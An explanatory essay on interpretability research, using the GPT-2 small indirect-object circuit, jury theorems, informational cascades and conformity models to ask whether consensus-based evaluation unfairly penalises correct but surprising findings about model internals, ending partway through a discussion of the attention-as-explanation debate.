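# How evaluation by consensus penalizes correct but novel findings about model internals

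## What counts as a finding about a model's internals, and who decides that it is right?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training process, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network takes to get from a question to an answer. Researchers have to work those steps out afterwards by experiment, and they publish claims that a particular part of the network does a particular job.

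Claims about a model's internals are hard to check because there is no designer to ask. In practice, people often judge a new claim by whether it fits the output of other methods, the published literature, or their own sense of what the network should be doing. This consensus evaluation takes little effort and should catch a good deal of nonsense, but it might also give a bad score to a correct finding that nobody expected. Whether it does, and how often, is an empirical question.

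### One sentence inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters (tiny by current standards), completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains a large part of how the model does this, and the explanation uses most of the field's basic vocabulary.

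The model produces a score for every possible next word. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences of this type, the gap averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to study. Here, the components are attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words in a text to a later position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and researchers refer to each one by layer and number, as in "head 9.9".

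Activation patching is one way to find out which of the 144 heads matter for "Mary". Researchers run the model on the original sentence, then on the same sentence with unrelated names. They then repeat the first run with a single head's internal value replaced by its value from the second. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, that head was carrying something about the names that the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which confines the swap to chosen routes through the network, and they worked backwards from the output. The preference dropped sharply when they swapped heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Further tests showed that these heads copy names. Given a name, they push it into the top five candidates for the next word more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

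Four heads in earlier layers stop these "name mover" heads from copying "John" by steering them away from the repeated name. Heads in even earlier layers detect the repetition. Together, the heads collect the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output what is left.

A circuit is a small part of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. This one has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it by knocking out all the other heads, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences with random names. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the original gap. Surprisingly, knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle or doing something else took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also reported that their account is incomplete. They searched for the sets of heads whose removal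 did the most damage, and after removing some of these sets, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The second "John" matters a great deal to the output "Mary", though a person asked which words lead to that output would probably point at "Mary". When Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", the model rates "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

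A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether the current name has occurred before, from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses. Probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for, so they are poorly suited to discovering unexpected ones.

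A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Because nobody picks the items in advance, they can in principle include things no one had in mind. But researchers still have to name them, usually by reading the inputs on which an item is most active, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may project familiar concepts onto the model at this stage. The rewriting also loses information. In one test they cite, putting the rewritten values back into GPT-2 small cut its performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on task-specific text, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text.

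Findings vary in how much they claim. "Head 9.9 matters here" is a claim about location, which patching tests fairly directly. "Head 9.9 copies names" is a claim about function. "The model strikes out repeated names" is a claim about an algorithm, and it goes well beyond any single measurement. Researchers can also honestly differ over wording alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) points out that equally valid explanations may differ in their level of abstraction or their framing.

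### The missing answer key

Ground truth is an independently known correct answer that one can check a finding against. There is none for how GPT-2 small processes the Mary sentence. The 2022 circuit is a widely used account, but it is itself a finding.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could tell whether an explanation of a model was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can hire annotators to write the correct explanations.

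There are exceptions, because researchers can set a small network's weights by hand or train a network in a way that forces it to use a known procedure. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known circuit for this same naming task, so they could check directly which connections a method got right. This kind of check is possible only for networks built to allow it.

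Without an answer key, it is important to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it regardless of its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness at all, because it measures plausibility instead.

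Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies' results can vary across tasks and models, and describes measuring faithfulness as still an open problem.

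The 87% figure above is one such proxy. It measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and more than one circuit can do that. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit that omits the backup heads and some of the heads that push against the right name. Its gap came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's came within 0.46. Judged on that number alone, finding the backup heads, the paper's most surprising discovery, would earn no credit. Wang and colleagues saw the cruder circuit's weakness only when they removed heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the damage.

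### Judging by agreement

Consensus evaluation takes four forms.

1. Match with other methods. A researcher describes a component using one technique and then tries another; if the descriptions differ, the original one is in trouble. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as a common way to validate a hypothesis.
2. Match with published findings. A new method or automated system earns credit for reproducing what human researchers have reported, often with a published circuit (a reference circuit) as the answer key. Haklay and colleagues call this replication-based evaluation.
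3. Match with human intuition. A heatmap over a photograph of a cat picks out the ears, and that seems right. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that an evocative picture can give a strong feeling of comprehension regardless of whether it depicts the network faithfully.
4. Approval by reviewers or judges. Peer reviewers advise on what gets published, and in automated evaluations the judge may be a language model.

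Studies mix these freely. When Haklay and colleagues tested an AI agent that explains the components of a circuit, they used GPT-5 to match the agent's explanations to published ones. Agreement can also influence what researchers choose to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on the naming task, gives several reasons for picking that task, including that the results can be compared with the existing literature. That reason is sensible, but it also leads researchers to keep studying one sentence that is already well studied.

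Leaderboards are a harder case, because a leaderboard is only a ranking by score, and everything depends on where the score comes from. ERASER, a benchmark for models that highlight the text supporting their answers, has both kinds of score side by side. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure how far the highlights overlap with passages that human annotators marked. That is agreement, and they are careful to say that it assesses plausibility. They also delete the highlighted words and run the model again:

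$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer $j$ on the full text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words $r$. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that a film review is negative, with or without the highlighted words. The score is then zero, even if people find the highlights sensible, because it is only the difference between the two probabilities. Either the model did not rely on those words or the rest of the text was enough without them.

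The circuit leaderboard of Mueller and colleagues goes further in this direction. It scores a circuit $C$ by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, $N$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component knocked out. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full network. They measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes and take the area under the curve, so that a method can't win through one lucky choice of size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that ranked circuit-finding methods in the same way. A method that returned a circuit nobody had ever proposed could top such a board. On a board that scored overlap with a reference circuit, the same method could come last.

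Even where an experiment on the model decides the answers, consensus can still decide which questions the benchmark includes, because somebody has to choose the tasks and the substitute inputs. Mueller and colleagues say that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. They chose two of their four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

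### True and unexpected

Cross the truth of a finding with whether people expected it, and there are four cases. The examples come from the Mary sentence.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Passes, and should. "Some heads copy the name Mary to the output." | Passes, and should not. "Without the name movers, the model cannot pick Mary." |
| **Unexpected** | Fails, and should not. "Other heads take over when the name movers are gone." | Fails, and should. "The word 'store' is what points the model to Mary." |

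This report is about the findings in the lower left cell, which are true and unexpected. "Passes" and "fails" show what would happen if agreement were the only test, which it rarely is.

Consensus evaluation is meant to catch findings in the next cell, which are false and unexpected. A claim is usually unexpected because it conflicts with what people have reason to believe, and many such claims are wrong. (The one about "store" is easy to rule out, since the model still preferred the right name when Wang and colleagues varied the places at random.) Interpretability gives more cause for suspicion than most fields. Sharkey and colleagues list explanations that failed basic sanity checks, and others that convinced people and later turned out to be false. But an explanation that convinces people on sight is closer to an expected finding than to an unexpected one, and consensus evaluation accepts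 it.

Both axes are simplifications. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", so "true" has to mean something like "accurate enough for the claim". What counts as "expected" also changes over time. The backup heads surprised their discoverers in 2022, but by 2025 Sharkey and colleagues were listing backup behaviour among the known difficulties for circuit-finding algorithms. That finding moved up a row within three years, and Mueller and colleagues count the task it came from among the most studied in the field. At least in this one case, the field accepted a surprising finding without much trouble.

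"Novel" also needs care, because it covers at least three things. A topic can be novel. No one had done a causal investigation of this kind on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, before Mueller and colleagues included it. There was no accepted answer to contradict, and the likely difficulty with such work is finding anyone qualified to assess it. A method can be novel, as path patching was in 2022, and still produce the answer everyone expected. A result can also be novel because it contradicts accepted belief, even if the methods and topic are old. Only this last kind belongs in the lower left cell by definition.

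The reviewer guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, tell reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its topic is niche. They separately warn that work without precedent tends to be harder to publish and that reviewers may be too conservative about it. They also tell reviewers who object that "the results contradict what I would expect" to consider confirmation bias. The same list warns against dismissing results as unsurprising, so reviewers can evidently penalise a paper for matching their expectations too.

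Each sense of "novel" requires different evidence. Data on who reviews unfamiliar topics, and how harshly, are evidence about novel topics. Benchmark scores are mostly evidence about novel methods. For results that contradict accepted belief, we need cases where somebody later established the truth by other means, or experiments that hold the quality of the work fixed and vary only whether the result agrees with what the judge already believed.

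## When does agreement track the truth?

If four out of five researchers think a claim about a network is right, that is some reason to believe it. The strength of that reason depends on how often each of them is right about similar claims and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have modeled this, mostly using juries, restaurants and doctors as examples. Their models can show how a group might come to reject a true finding, but not how often this happens among interpretability researchers.

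### Five judges and a majority vote

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result, his jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each member has the same probability $p$ of being right, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, so one member's error makes another's no more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

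A majority of five judges is right when at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{5-i}$$

If five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The group does better than any of its members because the others usually outvote a judge who is wrong.

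If each judge recognises a counterintuitive truth only 40% of the time, the same formula gives a 32% chance that the majority will recognise it, and adding judges lowers that chance.

| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

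The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who are usually right across a wide range of questions can do worse than a coin toss on a narrow class of them, such as trials where a witness seems honest but is lying. The backup heads in GPT-2 small may be another example, since a well-informed person would probably have expected the model to fail without its name mover heads.

A good overall record can hide this problem. Suppose that the judges are right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of all questions and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, which makes 70% overall. A majority of five is then right about 80% of the time. The figure for an enormous group is also 80%, but that group gets every ordinary question right and every counterintuitive one wrong. Anyone who checked it against questions with known answers would find it reassuring, especially if those questions were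 mostly ordinary ones. (Some scoring rules try to recover what a knowledgeable minority knows, but a plain majority vote throws it away.)

Condorcet also assumed that all the judges are equally good, which won't be true on a topic that few people have studied. If one specialist is right 90% of the time and four colleagues are right 60% of the time, a majority of the five is right only 79% of the time. The colleagues would do better to leave the decision to the specialist, provided they can tell who the specialist is.

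### Mistakes that judges share

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the reasons: they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same methods.

In one classical model, each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose four of the five judges who are right 70% of the time copy the fifth half the time and otherwise think for themselves. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 73%. At this rate of copying, a large group would be right 70% of the time, no better than the leader alone, because when the leader is wrong only about 35% of the others are right. If the others copied less than about 29% of the time, a large enough group would outvote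 a mistaken leader.

Explanation methods can share mistakes even when their developers work independently. Suppose five methods all measure the importance of a group of attention heads by how much knocking it out harms the model's performance. All five would underrate the name mover heads, because other heads take over when those are knocked out. The methods' agreement would add almost nothing to the result of any one of them. Researchers would need to measure how far the methods in actual use agree, and whether their agreement is evidence that they are right.

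If we consider only cases where the judges share the same body of evidence, that evidence no longer varies, so their remaining errors may well be independent. But some bodies of evidence are misleading, and in those cases the judges are right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, which almost never hold together in realistic problems. A growing group therefore becomes only about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

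### Following the people in front

Judges on a panel can vote at the same time, but researchers usually learn others' conclusions before forming their own. Two papers from 1992 showed that this alone can lead a group of sensible people to the wrong answer.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and everyone has also had one private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same is true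 of everyone after him, and all 100 people end up at A, although their tips together overwhelmingly favoured B.

If the second person had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Ignoring it was sensible for her, but it kept her evidence from everyone else. Banerjee calls the resulting harm to the others a "herd externality". He finds that society might do better if it stopped the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

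In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often people who can see others' decisions end up agreeing on the wrong one. In their basic model, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something, such as a new explanation of a circuit, that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has private evidence that points the right way, say, 70% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

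1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows her own evidence.
2. The second person can tell from this decision what the first one's evidence was. If her own points the same way, she follows it. If it points the other way, the two cancel out and she tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people made different decisions, the third person learns nothing from them and follows her own evidence, just as the first one did. If they made the same decision, she goes along with it even if her own evidence disagrees.
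4. The fourth person knows that the third would have gone along in any case. She therefore learns nothing from the third person's decision. Like the third, she has only the first two decisions and her own private evidence to go on, so she goes along too. So does everybody after her.

From the third person on, this is an informational cascade: people's decisions no longer depend on their own evidence.

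Suppose that the explanation is in fact right. Both of the first two people have correct evidence with probability 0.49. The first has correct evidence and the second does not with probability 0.21, and half of the time the coin makes the second agree with the first anyway. A correct cascade therefore starts after two people with probability $0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595$. By the same reasoning, a wrong one starts with probability $0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195$. The remaining 0.21 is the chance that the two disagree, in which case the next two people start again from scratch. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is about 1 in 2,400. In the long run the share of wrong cascades is

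$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.25$$

The group is wrong about 25% of the time, however many people join it. One person alone would be wrong 30% of the time. If 25 people had pooled their evidence and followed what most of it supported, they would have been wrong only 2% of the time.

Even if the third person's own evidence is against the explanation, she should still put the chance that it is right at 57%, so she adopts it. An outsider who later sees ten people in a row adopt it might treat them as ten independent judges and calculate a probability of over 99.9% that it is right. The correct figure is about 75%, the same as after the first two people. The number of people who agree is a poor measure of the strength of a consensus if most of them joined because of the consensus.

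Because a cascade contains so little evidence, it is also easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public evidence can break one, even if it is slightly weaker than each person's private evidence. They calculate that a queue of 1,000 people whose private evidence is 75% accurate ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if, on average, one piece of evidence becomes public along the way, and to 98% with ten. In this model, a dissenter who publishes data that others can check has a good chance of being heard.

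Peer review is one of their examples. If a second journal's referee learns that the first journal rejected a paper, he has some reason to reject it too, and a third referee has more. This kind of cascade can only end in rejection, because the first acceptance ends the process. They also apply the idea to scientific theories. Even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory, so they have to rely on other people's verdicts, and the reputation of a theory's early supporters should then affect whether it spreads. In an extreme case of their model, the first person's evidence is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's. The second person then defers to her, as does everyone after, so the whole group is only as reliable as she is.

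*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review by the same three economists and a new co-author, reports that cascades in theoretical models pool information poorly and lead to inaccurate decisions. This result depends on some strong assumptions. In the basic model, people choose between two actions. The 1992 paper notes that when people can choose from a continuous range, behaviour generally converges on the correct action, because small differences in what they know then show up in what they do. (Banerjee's model has a continuous range and still produces herds, but only because a near miss earns nothing.) Most importantly, people in these models cannot see each other's evidence. Scientific papers contain data, and interpretability papers often come with code, so a reader who reruns the experiment is not in a cascade, though one who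 knows only that a circuit is "established" might be.

### Sharing the evidence can end the search

Zollman (2007) found that in some situations a scientific community is more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. Sharing the evidence as well as the verdict, the obvious remedy for cascades, can therefore backfire.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model in detail. Doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old one's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and they start with random opinions about it. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients the treatment she currently prefers. She then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and revises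 her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The doctors hide no results from these colleagues and have no desire to conform.

Sometimes the new treatment gets a run of poor results by chance. If every doctor hears about them, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects data that could correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only a few others, some miss the poor results and keep using the new treatment, and their later results can persuade the rest. Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors arranged in a ring, in a wheel (a ring plus one doctor connected to everyone) and in a network where everyone talks to everyone. He also tried every possible network of six. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were right less often.

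In this model, people who are in touch see each other's evidence, but they get no more of it once people stop trying the treatment. In the cascade model, each new person brings new evidence that nobody else sees. Interpretability could suffer from either problem. Nobody finds out whether an unfashionable hypothesis about a neural network is true unless someone runs the experiments.

The effect is fragile, though. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with the better treatment's success rate ranging from 50.1% to 70%, with up to 6,000 patients per batch, and with groups of 4 to 100 doctors. Sparse communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with few doctors, small batches and a tiny difference between the treatments. Otherwise it slowed the doctors down. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest reading the model as a story about what could happen, which then calls for further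 investigation.

It probably matters little for questions like the ones about the Mary sentence. A researcher can test GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences at once, so a run of bad luck like the one that misleads Zollman's doctors is unlikely. It could matter more where each test means training a large model or spending months on analysis by hand. *Better than Best* also supports the more general idea that a group should keep different approaches alive for a while before settling on one. Its model is quite different from Zollman's, with people searching for good solutions to a complicated problem. Groups whose members copy any better solution they see do better than groups whose members always copy the best one, because they explore more before they settle.

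### Wanting to fit in

So far everybody has cared only about being right. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, take a model much like Zollman's and add a preference for doing what one's colleagues do. A researcher values option A at

$$u_A = k(a-b) + \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A+\beta_A}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of her neighbours in the network who chose A and B in the last round. The fraction is her own estimate of how often A succeeds, where $\alpha_A$ and $\beta_A$ are roughly the numbers of successes and failures she knows about. $k$ is the weight she puts on conformity. She calculates a value for B in the same way and picks the option with the higher value.

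In the simulations, groups of ten researchers in random networks chose between A, which succeeded 50% of the time, and B, which succeeded 55% of the time. Each setting had about 10,000 runs. Without conformity, the group settled on B in 96% of runs. The figure was still 96% with conformity at $k = 0.0005$, but it fell to 55% at $k = 0.1$, where everyone ended up doing A in 44% of runs.

A weight of 0.1 is large here. If one more neighbour chooses A than B, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.1, a swing of 0.2, while B's real advantage is only 0.05. The 55% therefore reflects a group in which social pressure outweighs the evidence, leaving its choices close to chance. With more options it does correspondingly worse. At $k = 0.5$ the group found the best of three options 34% of the time, the best of four 25% of the time, and the best of five 19% of the time. Without conformity it still found the best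 of five more than 88% of the time. The simulations do not measure how large $k$ is in any actual field.

Conformity also makes it hard to know what people think. At $k = 0.1$ all ten researchers did the same thing in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better option in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor give a historical parallel. In the 1720s Charles Maitland, a physician, knew that variolation (deliberately giving someone a mild case of smallpox) protected patients, because he had overseen the procedure in Turkey. Back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other physicians, so someone counting English doctors' votes would have recorded him as a sceptic.

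The shape of the network also affects which answer researchers settle on. At $k = 0.1$, researchers in a ring settled on B 87% of the time, compared with only 57% in a wheel. In a ring, a researcher on the border between the two camps has one neighbour on each side, so the social pressure cancels out and she follows her evidence. The researcher at the hub of a wheel has the most influence but is also under the most pressure. Once conformity was strong enough, two tight cliques joined by a single link often settled permanently on different answers.

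Conformity has better results in other models. In Zollman's *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010), people sometimes become more reliable by copying their neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that each person in that model gets one piece of evidence at the start and can share only an opinion, so copying the majority is the only way to pool what everyone knows, much as in Condorcet's theorem. Researchers who can see each other's data have little need to copy opinions. Mohseni and Williams (2019) also let people share only opinions, but listeners in their model allow for the possibility that a speaker is just conforming. Their group always finds the truth in the long run, whereas the group in Weatherall and O'Connor's model can stay wrong indefinitely.

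Their main result held up when researchers could occasionally ignore social pressure and try the option they privately preferred. Conformity still did harm in the vast majority of networks. The exception was the network where everyone talks to everyone, in which strong conformity combined with occasional experiments improved the outcome because it stopped the whole group from jumping to a conclusion at once.

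### The case for the majority

All these models specify a right answer and are used to test whether the group finds it. A reviewer, by contrast, has to judge many surprising claims without knowing which are true. If most of them are false, she is right to be quite sceptical.

Suppose that 5% of surprising claims are true, and that a typical test comes out positive for 80% of true claims (its power) and 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 surprising claims, 50 are true, and 40 of these pass the test. The other 950 are false, and 47 or 48 of these pass as well. A surprising claim that has passed the test is therefore true only 46% of the time, so a reviewer who finds it interesting but doesn't believe it yet is right.

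Working with odds makes it easy to see what further evidence does. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the same factor:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = \text{odds before} \times 16$$

A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 19. One positive result raises the odds to 16 to 19, which is the 46% above. A second, independent positive result raises them to 256 to 19, or 93%.

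| Chance of truth beforehand | After one positive test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By this calculation, it is fair for a reviewer to accept an expected claim after one good experiment and to ask for a second before accepting a surprising one, because both claims then end up at about the same level of confidence (94% and 93%). Researchers reporting a surprising result will feel that the reviewer is applying a double standard. They do have to do more work, but the reviewer is accepting about the same risk of publishing something false in both cases.

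But the second test has to be independent of the first. Suppose one false positive in five comes from a flaw that both tests share, such as an unsuitable choice of substitute input in activation patching. After two positive results, the surprising claim then has a 74% chance of being true, instead of 93%. A sceptic therefore has good reason to ask for a different kind of test rather than a repeat of the same one.

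The weak point of the argument is the 5%, which is only an illustration. A reviewer has to find her own figure, and she can get a real base rate from the record of similar claims that somebody later checked. If she relies instead on the number of colleagues who believe otherwise, she may be counting a cascade as a thousand independent opinions, in which case her figure will be too low.

### Low priors and fixed penalties

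A claim with a justifiably low prior needs more evidence to establish, but a finite amount is enough. With tests as good as these, a claim that starts at a probability of one in a million needs six independent positive results to reach 94%. That is a lot of work, but a determined researcher could do it.

In the bottom row of the table, the judge gives the claim no chance at all. No amount of evidence will change her mind, because sixteen times zero is still zero. Few people would admit to such a prior, but a scoring rule can have the same effect. If a benchmark grades a new circuit purely by its overlap with a published one, then including a component outside the published circuit lowers the method's score, whatever experiments show about that component.

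Weatherall and O'Connor's model contains a milder version of this. Suppose a researcher has three neighbours who all choose A. With $k = 0.1$, she will switch to B only if she thinks it succeeds at least 60 percentage points more often than A. The real difference is 5 points, and more data makes her more certain of that, so more evidence will never make her switch even though her beliefs are accurate.

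Rejecting a finding out of conformity can look the same from outside as rejecting it because the evidence seems unconvincing. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, began requiring student doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies. About 10% of the mothers in his clinic had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door, where midwives worked. The death rate fell sharply after he introduced hand washing, but his colleagues rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor think that conformity probably played a part. But they accept that the other doctors may have had very low priors, since hand washing didn't fit any theory of disease at the time, and may have found the idea incredible even after taking his figures into account. Or the doctors may have discounted his data because they thought he was a quack.

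The three explanations call for different remedies. Doctors with very low priors needed more data, while those who distrusted Semmelweis needed the same data from somebody else. More data would have done little for doctors who were afraid of standing out, because they needed other doctors to accept the claim with them. We can't tell from one rejection which explanation applies, but we might be able to from a series of them. If resistance to a claim falls as independent results come in, at roughly the rate that the odds would suggest, people probably had a low prior. If it hasn't fallen after several good replications, something other than the evidence is sustaining it.

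## Do explanation methods that agree, or look right to people, describe the model correctly?

Agreement between explanation methods is good evidence only if the methods don't make the same mistakes. Researchers began to measure this agreement during a debate about attention.

### The attention dispute

In many text classifiers of the late 2010s, an attention layer gave each input word a weight, and the model based its answer on the weighted average of the words' internal values. Researchers coloured the words by weight and often presented this heatmap as the reason for the model's answer.

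Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice in two ways, mostly on LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and blend each word's internal value with those of its neighbours. One test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted.

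They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose two methods rank the words of the review "a dull, lifeless film":

| | dull | lifeless | film | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Method 2 | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |

Four words make six pairs. The methods order four of the pairs the same way and two differently: "dull" and "lifeless", and "film" and "a".

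$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 67% here. Tau is low in this example even though both methods give the same top two words.

On IMDb film reviews, attention and gradients had an average tau of 0.37, meaning they ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On posts about baseball and hockey, tau was around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed considerably better on nearly every dataset. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler model that doesn't blend neighbouring words. With that model, tau between attention and gradients on the film reviews was about 0.65, and noise alone would not explain the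 increase from 0.37.

For the other test, they kept a trained model fixed and looked for different attention weights that would give the same answer. In one negative review, the model put a heavy weight on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its answer. They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the "waste" and "was" experiment, because Jain and Wallace had put in new weights by hand, separately for each text, and no model had learned to produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

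They backed this up with experiments. Forcing all the attention weights to be equal barely hurt performance on the two news datasets (baseball against hockey, and business against world news), so attention was doing little work there and those datasets could not settle anything. They then trained whole models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This worked, but the weights were less extreme than the hand-made ones. As a further check, they gave the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, where 1 is perfect. The original weights evidently contain some real information about which words matter. (On one of the four datasets, a medical one about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.)

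So both sides accepted that low agreement with other methods counted against attention. Jain and Wallace did warn that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Interventions on the model gave firmer evidence. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that removing the highest attention weight often had more effect than removing a lower one, but in many cases had little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites the dispute as a reason to knock out components instead of reading their weights. Even where attention agrees with other methods, it may not be very useful as an explanation. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures, and their experiments with people still gave evidence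 against using it as an explanation. However, they studied trust and reliance rather than faithfulness.

### Relatives on the panel

If attention fails because it disagrees with established methods, those methods should at least agree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested whether they do in *Order in the Court* (2021) and a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They used five datasets: two of film reviews, two that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and one of possibly duplicate questions from the website Quora. On each dataset they trained an LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). They compared attention with five attribution methods.

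- LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the results.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input.
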